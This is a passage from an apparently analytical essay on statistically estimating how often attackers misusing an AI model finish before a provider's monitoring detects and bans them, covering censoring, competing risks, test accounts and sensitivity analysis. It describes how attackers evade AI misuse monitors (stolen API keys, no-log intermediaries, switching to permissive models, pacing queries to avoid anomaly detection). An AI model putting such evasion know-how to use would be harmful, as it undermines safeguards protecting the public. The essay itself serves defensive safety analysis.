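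Growth in the number of attackers has a similar effect. If the number doubles every month, most attackers started recently, and any recent starters already in the ban records must have been caught quickly. With a constant detection hazard and a true mean detection time of 60 days, the average detection time among accounts banned in any given week would be only 25 days.

The starting date can also be wrong. After detecting an attacker, a provider can search its logs for the first misuse, but the logs may be incomplete. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a platform that reached Claude through a service that kept no data. Other attackers used stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use the model, so their activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. One group used a stolen key for about three weeks, and a politically motivated hacker ran a month-long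 campaign entirely on stolen keys.

### Planting test accounts

A provider can compensate for the attackers missing from its data by running its own test attacks. Testers open accounts, misuse the model according to a script and record when they started. The provider then knows how many accounts it should have caught.

If a monitor misses a share $m$ of such accounts, it catches all $n$ of them with probability $(1-m)^n$. Suppose it catches all 60 in a test. At 95% confidence, the provider can rule out any value of $m$ that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The limit is where

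$$(1-m)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx 4.9\%$$

A detector with a perfect score on 60 accounts could still miss almost 5% of attackers, or about two a year if 40 people a year attempt a project.

If a monitor catches all $n$ accounts in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about $3/n$. Getting the limit down to 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 accounts with no misses. A single miss among 3,000 raises the limit to 0.16%, and the provider would then need a test of about 4,700 accounts with no more than one miss to get back to 0.1%.

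Sixty accounts also provide less evidence if they resemble one another. Suppose the testers wrote six scripts and used each one ten times. If the monitor treats all copies of a script alike, the test has only six independent results and the limit is 39%. Even 3,000 different scripts would cover only the kinds of misuse the testers thought of.

Planted accounts can also be used to measure detection time, as long as the analyst handles the misses correctly. Suppose 20 accounts run for up to 30 days. The monitor catches 15 of them, after ten days on average, and has not caught the other five when the test ends. For those five, the provider knows only that detection takes more than 30 days. Statisticians call this *censoring*. Reporting a mean of ten days would ignore the five accounts altogether. Under a constant hazard, the correct estimate is the number of detections divided by the total time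 under observation:

$$\frac{15}{15 \times 10 + 5 \times 30} = 0.05 \text{ per day}$$

The estimated mean detection time is therefore 20 days, twice the average among the accounts that the monitor caught.

### The attackers nobody ever detects

The same test results could also mean that the monitor can never catch 15% of such accounts and catches the rest after 14 days on average. This explanation fits the 20 accounts about as well as a single constant hazard does, but the two predict very different escape rates for long projects. Over 90 days, about 1% of attackers escape if the hazard is constant, compared with about 15% if the monitor can never catch some accounts.

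A longer test would help, but it could still mislead. Medical researchers face this problem when they estimate what share of patients are cured. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) simulated 5,000 people who would all eventually have the event being studied, so the true share of immune people was zero. They stopped observing these people after two to three units of time. Standard statistical tests indicated that some of them were immune and that the observation had lasted long enough to show it. The fitted model put the immune share at about 55%. When the researchers followed the same simulated people for six to seven units, the estimate fell to 25%.

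The estimates went wrong because the hazard rose and fell in waves and was close to zero whenever observation ended. Putter and Andersen acknowledge that this looks contrived, but AI monitoring could produce something similar. If a provider investigates some kinds of misuse only every few months, it will catch few of the attackers behind them between investigations, and the rest may look undetectable until the next one. Anthropic mentions one such investigation, which covered 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

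Putter and Andersen also object that patients who never relapse may have died of something else first. Similarly, an attacker who never appears in the ban records may have finished, given up or moved to another provider. A single "never detected" category combines all of these attackers, although only some of them are dangerous.

The best evidence on attackers whom the monitors miss probably comes from outsiders. Anthropic found an influence operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from the organisations behind All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. It found an operation in Kenya through a tip from OpenAI.

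Suppose outsiders report 20 attackers and the provider finds that it had already flagged 15 of them. If outsiders are equally likely to notice any attacker, the provider's monitors catch about three quarters of all attackers. But careless attackers are probably easier for both outsiders and the monitors to detect, so the true share is likely to be lower. Anthropic does not report how many of the accounts in the tips it receives it had already flagged.

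### Kaplan's study of plot durations

A study of terrorism shows how some gaps in the data can be corrected. In *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, Kaplan (2012) searched prosecution records and an earlier list of plots and found 35 specific plans to attack Americans that had ended between September 11, 2001 and June 30, 2011. Twenty-eight ended in arrests and seven in attacks or attempted attacks.

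Nobody knows exactly when most plots began, but Kaplan was able to use court documents and other public sources to set an earliest and a latest plausible start date for 30 of the 35. In the plot against the Fort Dix military base in New Jersey, the earliest date was January 3, 2006, when the plotters practised shooting. The latest was August 11, 2006, when one of them scouted the base. The plot ended with arrests on May 7, 2007, so it lasted between 269 and 489 days.

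Let $S(t)$ be the chance that a plot lasts longer than $t$ days. Kaplan assumes that the true start is equally likely to be any day between the two dates. The probability of a plot ending when the Fort Dix plot did is then proportional to

$$S(269) - S(489)$$

The data also omit plots that had not ended by June 2011, so long plots are underrepresented. Kaplan corrects for this *truncation* by dividing each plot's probability by the chance that a plot with those starting dates would end within the study period. He then finds the curve $S$ that makes the 30 observations together most probable.

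A constant hazard gives a mean plot duration of 282 days. A model with two stages fits significantly better ($p = 0.006$), so Kaplan rejects the constant hazard. A two-stage model with equal mean stage lengths fits about as well as one that lets them differ, and it gives a mean duration of 270 days with a standard error of 41. Under this model, 95% of plots last between 33 and 750 days. A curve fitted without assuming a shape gives almost the same mean, 268 days.

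The models give nearly the same mean plot length but different shares of short plots. The calculated share of plots that end within 30 days is 10% under the constant hazard and 2% under the model with two equal stages. This difference matters a great deal in a race model because the attackers who beat the provider are mostly the fast ones.

Kaplan suggests that plotters first settle on a target and a method, and then organise the attack, but the better fit isn't evidence that these are the two stages. When he lets the stages differ, their means are 97 and 174 days. The total time has the same distribution in either order, so it's impossible to tell from the data which stage comes first. *Phase-type models for competing risks, with emphasis on identifiability issues* (Lindqvist, 2022) studies this kind of ambiguity in stage models where the process can end in more than one way.

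A more serious limitation for a race model is that Kaplan measures the time until the attack or the arrest, whichever comes first. The 270 days are therefore the shorter of the completion time and the ban time, and can't be used as an estimate of either one. They also exclude plots that ended without an attack or an arrest.

Separating the time to attack from the time to intervention requires further assumptions. If the two times were independent and had constant hazards, the seven attacks among 35 plots would imply that the attack hazard is a fifth of the total. An average plot would then take 1,410 days, or almost four years, to lead to an attack if nobody intervened. However, Kaplan's data are inconsistent with a constant hazard and cannot be used to test independence.

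### Seeing only the first clock to stop

Tsiatis proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (1975) that this second problem is general. He considered animals exposed to several possible causes of death. Each animal dies of one cause, and the researcher never learns when the others would have killed it. He showed that for any pattern of deaths the researcher observes, some model with independent causes reproduces it exactly. A good fit by such a model is therefore not evidence that the causes are independent.

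The same applies to completion and detection. Suppose that bans in the running example take effect immediately and that a provider can see how every race ends. It would see that races last 7.5 days on average and that attackers win 25% of them, but not how much more time the banned attackers would have needed. They would have needed another 30 days on average if the clocks are independent, but without that assumption they could have been about to finish or nowhere near it.

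| Mean time banned attackers still needed (illustrative example) | Mean completion time without bans | Completion probability, no delay | Completion probability, two-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8 days | 25% | 90% |
| 30 days (independent clocks) | 30 days | 25% | 30% |
| 300 days | 233 days | 25% | 25.5% |

All three rows would produce identical records. The provider could estimate its current completion probability from those records but could not predict what would happen if bans took two days longer.

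Statisticians draw the same distinction. According to *Semiparametric regression on cumulative incidence function with interval-censored competing risks data*, such data identify the chance that a particular event has come first by a given date. They also identify the hazard of each event while the others are still possible. But *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* cautions that this hazard does not show what would happen without the competing event.

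In AI misuse, the time an attacker needs to succeed and the time the provider needs to catch them are probably dependent, because sending more queries a day shortens both. The attackers caught quickly would then tend to be those with the least left to do, and an analyst who assumed independence would underestimate the harm from catching attackers later.

Data on differences between individuals can sometimes make a competing risks model identifiable despite Tsiatis's result. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions for this in two common families of models, in which the differences either multiply the hazards or rescale the times. To use these conditions, a provider would have to assume that its attackers fit one of the two families.

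Observing both the ban time and the finishing time for the same person is more direct. The red-team test that Clymer and colleagues propose could do this, because members keep working after the developer would have banned them. The developer would see whether the people it detects early also finish early, at least among testers.

### Re-entry and completion time

Estimates of the re-entry rate depend on what share of returning attackers the provider recognises. Suppose it sees 8% of banned attackers come back. If it recognises half of all returns, the true re-entry rate is 16%, but if it recognises a tenth, the true rate is 80%. For an attack with five stages, where attackers keep their progress after a ban, the probability of completing all five is 13% in the first case and 57% in the second. The provider could narrow this range by having testers return after a ban and counting how many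 it recognises.

The provider's records contain almost nothing about completion time. Data on real intrusions, such as Holm's, don't measure how long attackers worked either.

The September 2026 report gives a few durations for cyberattacks. In one case, attackers went from first access to stealing data in bulk within hours. In another, they took about three hours to turn a single stolen credential into full control of a victim's cloud systems. These durations start when the attackers got into the victim's systems, which may be long after they first misused Claude. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable, so these attacks may have been faster than most.

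Even in physical security, where engineers can test barriers directly, measurements are often scarce. *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) combines the few available tests with expert judgement to estimate a probability distribution for the time it takes to get past each barrier, and then for the whole path. It criticises the usual practice of adding up a single, often worst-case, time for each barrier. It also discusses adjusting the times for fatigue, stress and other conditions that affect how people perform.

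A simplified version of this approach shows how much the experts' opinions can change an estimate. Suppose testers work on a project for a total of 240 days and two finish. The mean completion time estimated from the data alone is 120 days. One expert expected 30 days and another 300, and the analyst gives each opinion as much weight as two observed completions. Combining the data with the first opinion gives four completions in 300 days, or a mean of 75 days. Combining the data with the second gives four in 840 days, or a mean of 210 days.

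If 200 testers had finished in 24,000 days of work, the two results would be 119 and 122 days, so the analyst's choice of expert would hardly matter. A trial that large would be expensive, and for biological weapons it would also be hard to run because the testers can't complete the real project.

### What providers publish

Public data contain few of the dates needed to estimate a race model's parameters. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. The campaign site No AI Lockout quotes a company figure of 1.45 million for the second half. The increase could come from more attackers, more users, better detection or stricter rules, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

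Anthropic has published much more detail about a small group of accounts. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies 13,873 observed actions by attack technique and gives each account a risk score, but it does not report when each account's misuse began, when the company detected it or when the ban took effect.

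The 832 accounts are also a selected group, which Guru and colleagues picked from a larger number of bans because they had enough detail about what the attackers did. An account banned after one or two messages leaves little to analyse, so the selection may favour attackers who lasted longer. Accounts that the company never detected are missing.

The data on techniques could still help in designing a stage model, but bans distort them. Two thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, an early step. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues infer that attackers use AI mainly in the early stages. That may be true, but bans also stop some attackers before they reach the later stages. In the five-stage example, every attacker intends to complete all the stages, yet only 6.3% of the attackers the provider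 bans have reached the last one. The similarity to 6.5% is a coincidence, but bans alone could produce a figure that low.

Changes over time are ambiguous for the same reason. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes a shift during the year from gaining access to a network to acting inside it. Attackers may have changed what they ask for, as the company suggests, but slower detection could produce the same shift. In the five-stage example, doubling the mean detection time to 20 days would raise the share of banned attackers who had reached the last stage from 6.3% to 11%, even if attackers' goals stayed the same. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to another trend in the data, the rise in the share of accounts with at least medium risk from 33% to 56%.

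The September 2026 report gives some dates, scattered across its cases. In one case, a team of Russian freelancers used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones. They created their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and started the drone project in mid-May. Anthropic gives no date for the ban, but the report covers only activity that the company disrupted by August, so the drone work lasted at most about three and a half months. The report does not estimate how many operations the company missed.

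Kaplan's method could make good use of such cases if providers published a little more about each one. An analyst would need the earliest and latest possible dates of the first misuse, the date of detection and the date access ended. Knowing how far the attacker had got would also help. Attackers could use detailed detection times to plan around bans, so providers have a reason to be careful, but they could share the data privately with a government institute or publish only summaries.

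### Whether to estimate the number of attempts

Kaplan could count attempts because attacks and arrests both become public. The 30 plots with usable dates ended within a 9.8-year period, a rate of 3.06 a year. Multiplying this rate by the mean duration of 0.74 years gives an average of 2.26 plots under way at any time, or 2.64 after allowing for the five plots without dates. An AI provider can't do the same calculation, because an attacker who gets all the help they want may leave no public trace.

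Some security researchers think it is a mistake to base long-term decisions on estimates of the probability of an attack. Wyss (2022), in the Sandia presentation *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, lists what that probability depends on. Someone has to want the outcome, find a weakness, and obtain the necessary tools and skills. They also have to accept the costs and the risk of failure, and prefer this target to every other target they know of. Any of these conditions can change quickly, and the estimate changes with them.

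Wyss's deeper objection is that these factors depend on one another. In a safety analysis, an engineer can estimate how often a pump fails separately from how bad the failure would be. But attackers choose their targets partly by how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they would do. A better defence can therefore deter them or send them to other targets, and a fixed attack probability omits both effects.

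AI providers already see attackers switch to other providers. One platform gave scientists covert access to Claude, and its operator modified the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. The number of attempts against one provider therefore depends partly on its competitors' safeguards.

Wyss proposes ranking attack scenarios by difficulty for the attacker and severity of consequences, and dealing first with those that are both easy and severe. Difficulty is a property of the target and changes more slowly than an attacker's intentions. He still considers attack probabilities useful in the short term, when intelligence about particular attackers can show which targets need protection now.

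The completion probability, which is the chance that an attacker who tries will finish, fits this approach fairly well because a provider can estimate it without knowing how many people will try. But safeguards also affect who tries, so the average over all attempts can be misleading.

Suppose 80 casual attackers each have a 5% chance of finishing and 20 skilled attackers each have a 30% chance, so 10 of the 100 finish on average. Stricter bans then deter 60 of the casual attackers and reduce the chances of those who still try to 3% for casual attackers and 25% for skilled ones. On average, 5.6 of the remaining 40 finish, so the completion probability has risen from 10% to 14% even though the safeguards have improved. The provider can avoid this misleading result by estimating the completion probability separately for attackers of a stated skill level, because in this example it falls for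 both groups.

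## How sensitive the conclusions are

Errors in a race model's inputs matter most when the estimated probability that the attacker finishes is low. If a project takes exactly 30 days and the provider needs two days to ban an attacker after detection, the provider has to detect the attacker by day 28 to stop the project. At a detection rate of 0.1 per day, the attacker finishes with probability $e^{-2.8}$, or 6.1%. If the true rate is half that, the probability is 25%.

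### Why low estimates are fragile

The *elasticity* of a result is the percentage by which it changes when an input rises by 1%. For a project of exactly $c$ days and a delay of $m$ days, it follows directly from the formula for the completion probability:

$$P = e^{-g(c-m)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\ln P}{d\ln g} = -g(c-m) = \ln P$$

In this example the elasticity is −2.8, so if the detection rate is 1% lower than the provider thinks, the completion probability is 2.8% higher, at 6.25% instead of 6.08%.

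The elasticity of the completion probability with respect to the detection rate equals the natural logarithm of that probability, so its magnitude grows as the probability falls. Halving the detection rate changes the completion probability to its square root, so one in a million becomes one in a thousand.

| Calculated completion probability (illustrative example) | Elasticity | If the true detection rate is 20% lower | If it is half as high |
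|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −1.4 | 33% | 50% |
| 6.1% | −2.8 | 11% | 25% |
| 1% | −4.6 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 0.1% | −6.9 | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| 1 in a million | −13.8 | 16 in a million | 0.1% |

The simplest race, with two exponential clocks and no delay, is much less sensitive. Its completion probability is $P = a/(a+g)$, and the elasticity is $-g/(a+g)$, or −0.75 in the running example. The elasticity never falls below −1, so halving the detection rate at most doubles the completion probability. With five equal stages and no delay, the elasticity is −1.9. More regular completion times therefore make the estimate more sensitive to the detection rate as well as lower. A provider that gets a low estimate from a model with many stages needs to measure the detection rate more accurately than one that gets a high estimate from a model with one stage.

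In the 30-day project with a two-day delay, the elasticity of the completion probability is −3.0 with respect to the completion time and only +0.2 with respect to the delay. Doubling the delay to four days raises the probability from 6.1% to 7.4%, whereas shortening the project to 20 days raises it to 17%. The completion time therefore has more influence here, but it is much harder to measure than the delay. The delay matters more when it is longer, because its elasticity is $gm$, which reaches 1.0 at ten days.

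### Averaging over what is unknown

A provider may have several plausible values for the detection rate and no way to choose between them. Suppose that 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 per day are equally likely, the project takes exactly 30 days and bans are immediate. The three completion probabilities are 22%, 5.0% and 0.25%. Their average is 9.2%, almost twice the probability at the middle detection rate.

Uncertainty about the rate raises the estimate, as differences between attackers do, because a low rate adds more to it than a high rate subtracts. The lowest of the three rates accounts for 81% of the average.

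*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* uses Jensen's inequality to show that replacing varied difficulties with their mean overstates the chance that repeated attempts succeed at least once. This applies to a monitor that checks every query, because each check is another attempt to catch the attacker. In the argument about biological weapons, the monitor has a 5% chance of catching each query, so 0.6% of attackers escape over 100 queries. If the chance is instead equally likely to be 1% or 9% for all 100 queries, the average is still 5%, but the escape probability is 18%.

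Averaging over the same three detection rates makes much less difference in the simplest race, where it raises the estimate from 25% to 26%. Averaging can also lower a high estimate. For a project that takes exactly five days, the completion probability is 61% at the middle rate and 58% when averaged over all three.

All of this assumes that the model is right and only its inputs are uncertain. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the probability of a disaster *given that the argument behind it is sound*. Let $A$ mean that the argument is sound and $X$ that the disaster happens. Then

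$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

In one example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument behind that figure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

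Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into those of theory, of the model and of calculation. Wrongly treating a race model's clocks as independent is a flaw in the model, and the apparent double counting in Clymer and colleagues' pseudo-code is a flaw in calculation. Even simple arithmetic goes wrong fairly often. Ord and colleagues conclude from studies of hospital drug charts that dose errors occur in about 1% to 2% of cases, and they consider one in a thousand a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in a simple calculation. At that rate, a safety case with 50 such calculations would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one mistake.

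Suppose a provider calculates a completion probability of 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that the calculation has a flaw and the true figure is 25%. The overall probability is then 1.3%, more than a hundred times the calculated one. Refining the calculation so that it gives 0.001% would barely change the overall probability. A second, independent argument for the same 0.01% would help far more. If it also had a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both arguments were flawed would be only 0.25%, and the overall probability would be about 0.07%.

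Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary risks, a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. But when the calculated probability is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. For instance, a 5% chance that the monitor cannot recognise a project at all keeps the overall completion probability at 5% or more, just as it would if 5% of attackers were never detected.

Expected harm can be more uncertain than the completion probability because it also depends on the damage per success, which is itself uncertain. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that rare, catastrophic attacks probably account for much of the expected damage, and that experts find it hard to include such extremes when estimating an average. According to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), uncertainty about a distribution's parameters distorts expected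 losses most when extreme events dominate.

### Separating chance from ignorance

The 9.2% in the last example could describe two different situations. A third of attackers might face each of the three detection rates, or all attackers might face the same rate and the provider doesn't know which. Risk analysts call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatory*, meaning it comes from chance, and the second *epistemic*, meaning it comes from ignorance.

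*Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Helton, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), a report for Sandia, argues that an analysis should keep uncertainty due to chance separate from uncertainty due to ignorance, including in its final results. Each set of values that the unknown quantities might have gives one curve showing how likely each outcome is, so the results form a family of curves.

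With 40 attempts a year, the three possible detection rates give the following results.

| Detection rate per day (illustrative example) | Completion probability | Expected completions per year | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22% | 8.9 | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 5.0% | 2.0 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 0.25% | 0.1 | 91% |
| Average of the three | 9.2% | 3.7 | 35% |

If the 9.2% came from differences between attackers, with each attacker's rate drawn separately, the expected number of completions would still be 3.7, but the chance of a year with none would be only 2%. With better measurement, the provider could learn which of the three rows applies, but it could not remove differences between attackers.

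In *Capturing the uncertainty in adversary attack simulations*, Sandia researchers Darby, Berry and Brooks apply this separation to the probability of interruption, the physical-security counterpart of a timely ban. They treat detection and delay times as random, and the attackers' equipment, training and knowledge of the site as unknown. They write that most evaluations assume a very capable attacker. This is cautious, but it can lead a site to overspend on one scenario and leave less for others.

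Probabilities may be the wrong way to express some of this ignorance. Darby's central point in *Evaluating Risk from Acts of Terrorism with Belief and Fuzzy Sets* is that a terrorist act, unlike an earthquake, is not random, because the attacker knows what they will attempt and only the defender is uncertain. Helton and colleagues describe several alternatives to probability. The simplest, interval analysis, assumes only that a quantity lies within a certain range. A provider that knew only that its detection rate was between 0.05 and 0.2 per day would report that an attacker's chance of finishing was between 0.25% and 22%, without giving an average. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) sorts such ways of expressing uncertainty into five levels, from identifying the worst case to presenting a family of risk curves with the confidence in each.

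### Finding the inputs that matter most

Working through the combinations by hand soon becomes impractical with three or more uncertain inputs. The usual alternative is *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeatedly draws random values, as Murray and colleagues do. An analyst can use two loops to separate chance from uncertainty about the inputs. The outer loop draws values for the uncertain inputs, such as the detection rate. For each draw, the inner loop simulates many individual attackers to produce one curve of the family.

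The draws must preserve any correlations between the inputs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* takes all the values in a draw from the same expert, because an expert who is pessimistic about one input may be pessimistic about the others too. Mixing values from different experts within a draw would let their errors cancel out and make the final result look more certain than it is.

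An analyst can then ask how much of the spread in the results comes from each input. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* answers this with two numbers, called Sobol' indices. Let $Y$ be the result, $X_i$ one input and $X_{-i}$ all the others:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[Y\mid X_i]\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad T_i = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[Y\mid X_{-i}]\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

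The *first-order index*, $S_i$, is the share of the variance that would disappear on average if the analyst learned the true value of that input. The *total-order index*, $T_i$, is the share that would remain on average if the analyst learned every other input. It is larger than $S_i$ when the input's effect depends on the values of the others. Analysts usually have to estimate both from simulations, and *Monte Carlo estimators of first- and total-orders Sobol' indices* (Azzini, Mara and Rosati, 2020) presents a way of sampling that gives more accurate estimates than the method in common use.

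The 30-day project, with a detection rate of 0.1 per day and a two-day delay, has a completion probability of 6.1%. If each of these three inputs is instead equally likely to be half or double its stated value, independently of the others, the average completion probability across the eight combinations is 17%.

| Input (illustrative example) | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|
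| Completion time (15 or 60 days) | 43% | 65% |
| Detection rate (0.05 or 0.2 per day) | 35% | 56% |
| Enforcement delay (1 or 4 days) | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The first-order indices add up to 78%. Nearly all of the rest comes from the interaction between completion time and detection rate, because slow detection does much more damage when the project is short. A provider in this position should spend its research budget on those two inputs and could use a rough guess for the delay. These results depend on the input ranges, so a provider unsure whether its bans take one day or two weeks would get different indices.

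*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applied a related method to its nine attack scenarios and found that all four factors, from the number of attackers to the damage per success, contributed about equally to the spread in total risk. Measuring one of them precisely would therefore not make the total much more certain.

The choice of experts can matter as much as any input. For one ransomware scenario, the same paper collected estimates from human experts and from language models acting as experts. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the language models' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human estimates implied a much larger increase in risk from AI, in some cases more than ten times larger. The paper calls its results illustrative and cautions against treating them as forecasts.

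### When fast attackers are also hard to catch

Most of the calculations so far treat the time an attacker needs to finish and the time until detection as independent. Skill could easily link them, since an expert may both finish sooner and attract less attention.

Suppose half of all attackers are novices, who need 50 days on average to finish and face a mean detection time of 5 days. The other half are experts, who need 10 days on average and face a mean detection time of 15 days. Both times are exponentially distributed within each group, and bans immediately follow detection. The averages across all attackers are 30 and 10 days, as in the running example, which gives a completion probability of 25%. But novices finish before detection 9% of the time and experts 60% of the time, so the true completion probability is 35%. Experts account for 87% of completions.

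Only part of the increase comes from the link between speed and detection. If the same completion and detection times were paired at random, variation between attackers would still raise the completion probability to 31%. The remaining three percentage points arise because the provider is slower to catch fast attackers.

A provider may know how each clock behaves separately but not how the two are linked, which by Tsiatis's result it cannot learn from seeing only the first clock to stop. It can still calculate the worst case. Pick any day $t$. An attacker who finishes before detection must either have finished by day $t$ or still be undetected on day $t$, because an attacker who is unfinished but detected by then has lost. The completion probability therefore cannot exceed the sum of those two probabilities:

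$$P(C<D) \le P(C\le t) + P(D>t) = 1 - \left(e^{-t/30} - e^{-t/10}\right)$$

This holds for every $t$, so the provider can choose the day that gives the lowest limit. The difference in brackets is largest when $e^{-t/30} = 1/\sqrt{3}$, at about 16.5 days, where it equals 0.385. The completion probability is therefore at most 61.5%.

No better limit is possible without more information. Kolmogorov posed the general problem, and Makarov and Rüschendorf solved it independently in 1982. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2024) corrects later versions of the solution and establishes when the limits can be reached exactly. In the running example, the completion probability reaches 61.5% if the fastest 61.5% of attackers are also the 61.5% whom the provider takes longest to detect and, within this group, faster attackers are detected sooner. It is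 zero if every attacker needs exactly three times as long to finish as the provider needs to detect them. Both cases keep the original example's two exponential distributions.

Medical researchers use the same limits when they ask what share of patients benefit from a treatment. A trial shows how some patients do with the treatment and how others do without it, but never both outcomes for the same person. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) therefore works with a range of possible shares.

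The range for completion narrows when completion times vary less. With five equal stages, the upper limit falls from 62% to 33%, compared with 9.5% for independent clocks. If every project takes exactly 30 days, dependence makes no difference, because completion time is the same for attackers the provider catches early and those it catches late.

A provider could also design for the worst case, but keeping the completion probability at or below 25% under *any* link between two exponential clocks would require a mean detection time of about 2.2 days instead of ten. That is a demanding target for protection against a worst-case link that is unlikely to occur in full. If the provider has some evidence about the link, it can include it in a simulation using a *copula*, a function that joins two distributions into a joint one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* lists copulas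 among the standard tools for this purpose.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

A detection rate measured on today's attackers depends on how they behave, so it no longer applies if they change their behaviour when the defence changes.

Consider an attacker who needs 300 queries and sends $v$ of them a day. Let the detection hazard be $0.02 + 0.00001v^2$ per day. The first term represents tips and audits, which don't depend on the attacker's pace. The second represents a monitor that looks for departures from normal traffic, for which the information per day grows with the square of the misuse rate. The project takes $300/v$ days, so with immediate bans the completion probability is

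$$P = \exp\left[-\frac{300}{v}\left(0.02 + 0.00001v^2\right)\right] = e^{-(6/v \,+\, 0.003v)}$$

At 300 queries a day, the project takes one day and 40% of attackers finish. At 45 queries a day, it takes almost a week and 76% finish, the highest share in this model. Below that pace, the extra days of exposure to tips and audits outweigh the gain from going slower.

Suppose a provider measures a hazard of 0.92 per day while all attackers send 300 queries a day. From that figure, it would predict that 0.2% of attackers finish a project lasting 6.7 days. If attackers slowed down, the true figure would be 76%. This is a worst case because the model assumes that attackers know the hazard well enough to choose the best pace.

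The response of attackers also changes which improvement is worth most.

| Change (illustrative example) | Attackers stay at 300 queries a day | Attackers choose the best pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 76% |
| Twice as many detections from tips and audits | 39% | 68% |
| Monitor twice as sensitive | 16% | 68% |
| Project needs twice as many queries | 16% | 58% |

If attackers don't change their pace in response, a better monitor is far more useful than more tips and audits. If they do, the two are equally useful. Making each answer less helpful, so that the project needs twice as many queries, works at least as well as any other measure in both cases, and attackers can't reduce the number of queries they need by changing pace.

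*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a related conclusion in a model of attacks on the financial system. For intentional events, it assumes the attacker chooses quantities that nature would otherwise determine, and it bases its results on the worst case. In that model, better detection diverts the attacker's limited effort towards irreversible harm, and only prevention lowers the minimum level of harm.

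*When to Invest in Security?* is a game-theoretic model of an attacker and a defender who each act at regular intervals. Suppose the attacker strikes every 100 days and needs three days to succeed, while the defender needs ten days to detect an attack and one to respond. A defender who checks every 20 days controls the system 79% of the time. Halving the detection time raises this to 84%, while doubling the time the attacker needs changes nothing. A defender who checks every 200 days controls the system only 26.5% of the time. At that interval, doubling the time the attacker needs raises the defender's share to 28%, while faster detection changes nothing. The effect of either change at one checking interval can therefore be useless for predicting its effect at another.

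Attackers usually have to give something up to respond to a defence. *PowerAlert* (Fawaz, Noureddine and Sanders, 2017) simulated an attacker who could suspend all activity to avoid random checks of a computer. When the checks were frequent enough, the attacker had to give up active time to lower the risk of detection.

*Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (Valizadeh and van Dijk, 2019) models a defender who can learn about the attack from every move the attacker makes. The long-run outcome depends on how fast the defender's chance of missing the next move falls. If that chance falls at least as fast as one over the square of the number of moves observed, the attacker gets stuck and has only a tiny chance of reaching a distant goal. If it levels off above zero, the attacker can reach any goal in a manageable time. In a long enough race, the provider's speed of learning could therefore matter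 more than its detection rate on the first day.

### Conclusions that survive

Comparisons between interventions are often more reliable than the probabilities behind them. Suppose a provider with a two-day delay can either raise its detection rate from 0.1 to 0.2 per day or eliminate the delay.

| Completion time, mean 30 days (illustrative example) | Now | Detection rate doubled | Delay abolished |
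|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential stage | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Five equal stages | 12% | 2.9% | 9.5% |
| Exactly 30 days | 6.1% | 0.4% | 5.0% |

The current completion probability varies by a factor of five across the rows, but doubling the detection rate is the better choice in all of them. This also holds in the top and bottom rows if the current detection rate is 0.05 or 0.2 per day.

Doubling the detection rate is better than abolishing the ban delay when the delay is short, but worse when it is long enough. For a project of exactly $c$ days, doubling the detection rate changes the exponent in the attacker's chance of success from $-g(c-m)$ to $-2g(c-m)$, while abolishing the delay changes it to $-gc$. The two are equal when $m = c/2$, so the break-even delay for a 30-day project is 15 days, whatever the detection rate. If the project is instead a single exponential stage with a mean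 of 30 days, the break-even delay is 6.7, 4.0 or 2.2 days at detection rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 per day. With a two-day delay, doubling the detection rate is better in both models at these rates, so the provider doesn't need to know which model is right. With a ten-day delay, the choice depends on the model, because abolishing the delay is better in the one-stage model and doubling the detection rate is better for a project of exactly 30 days.

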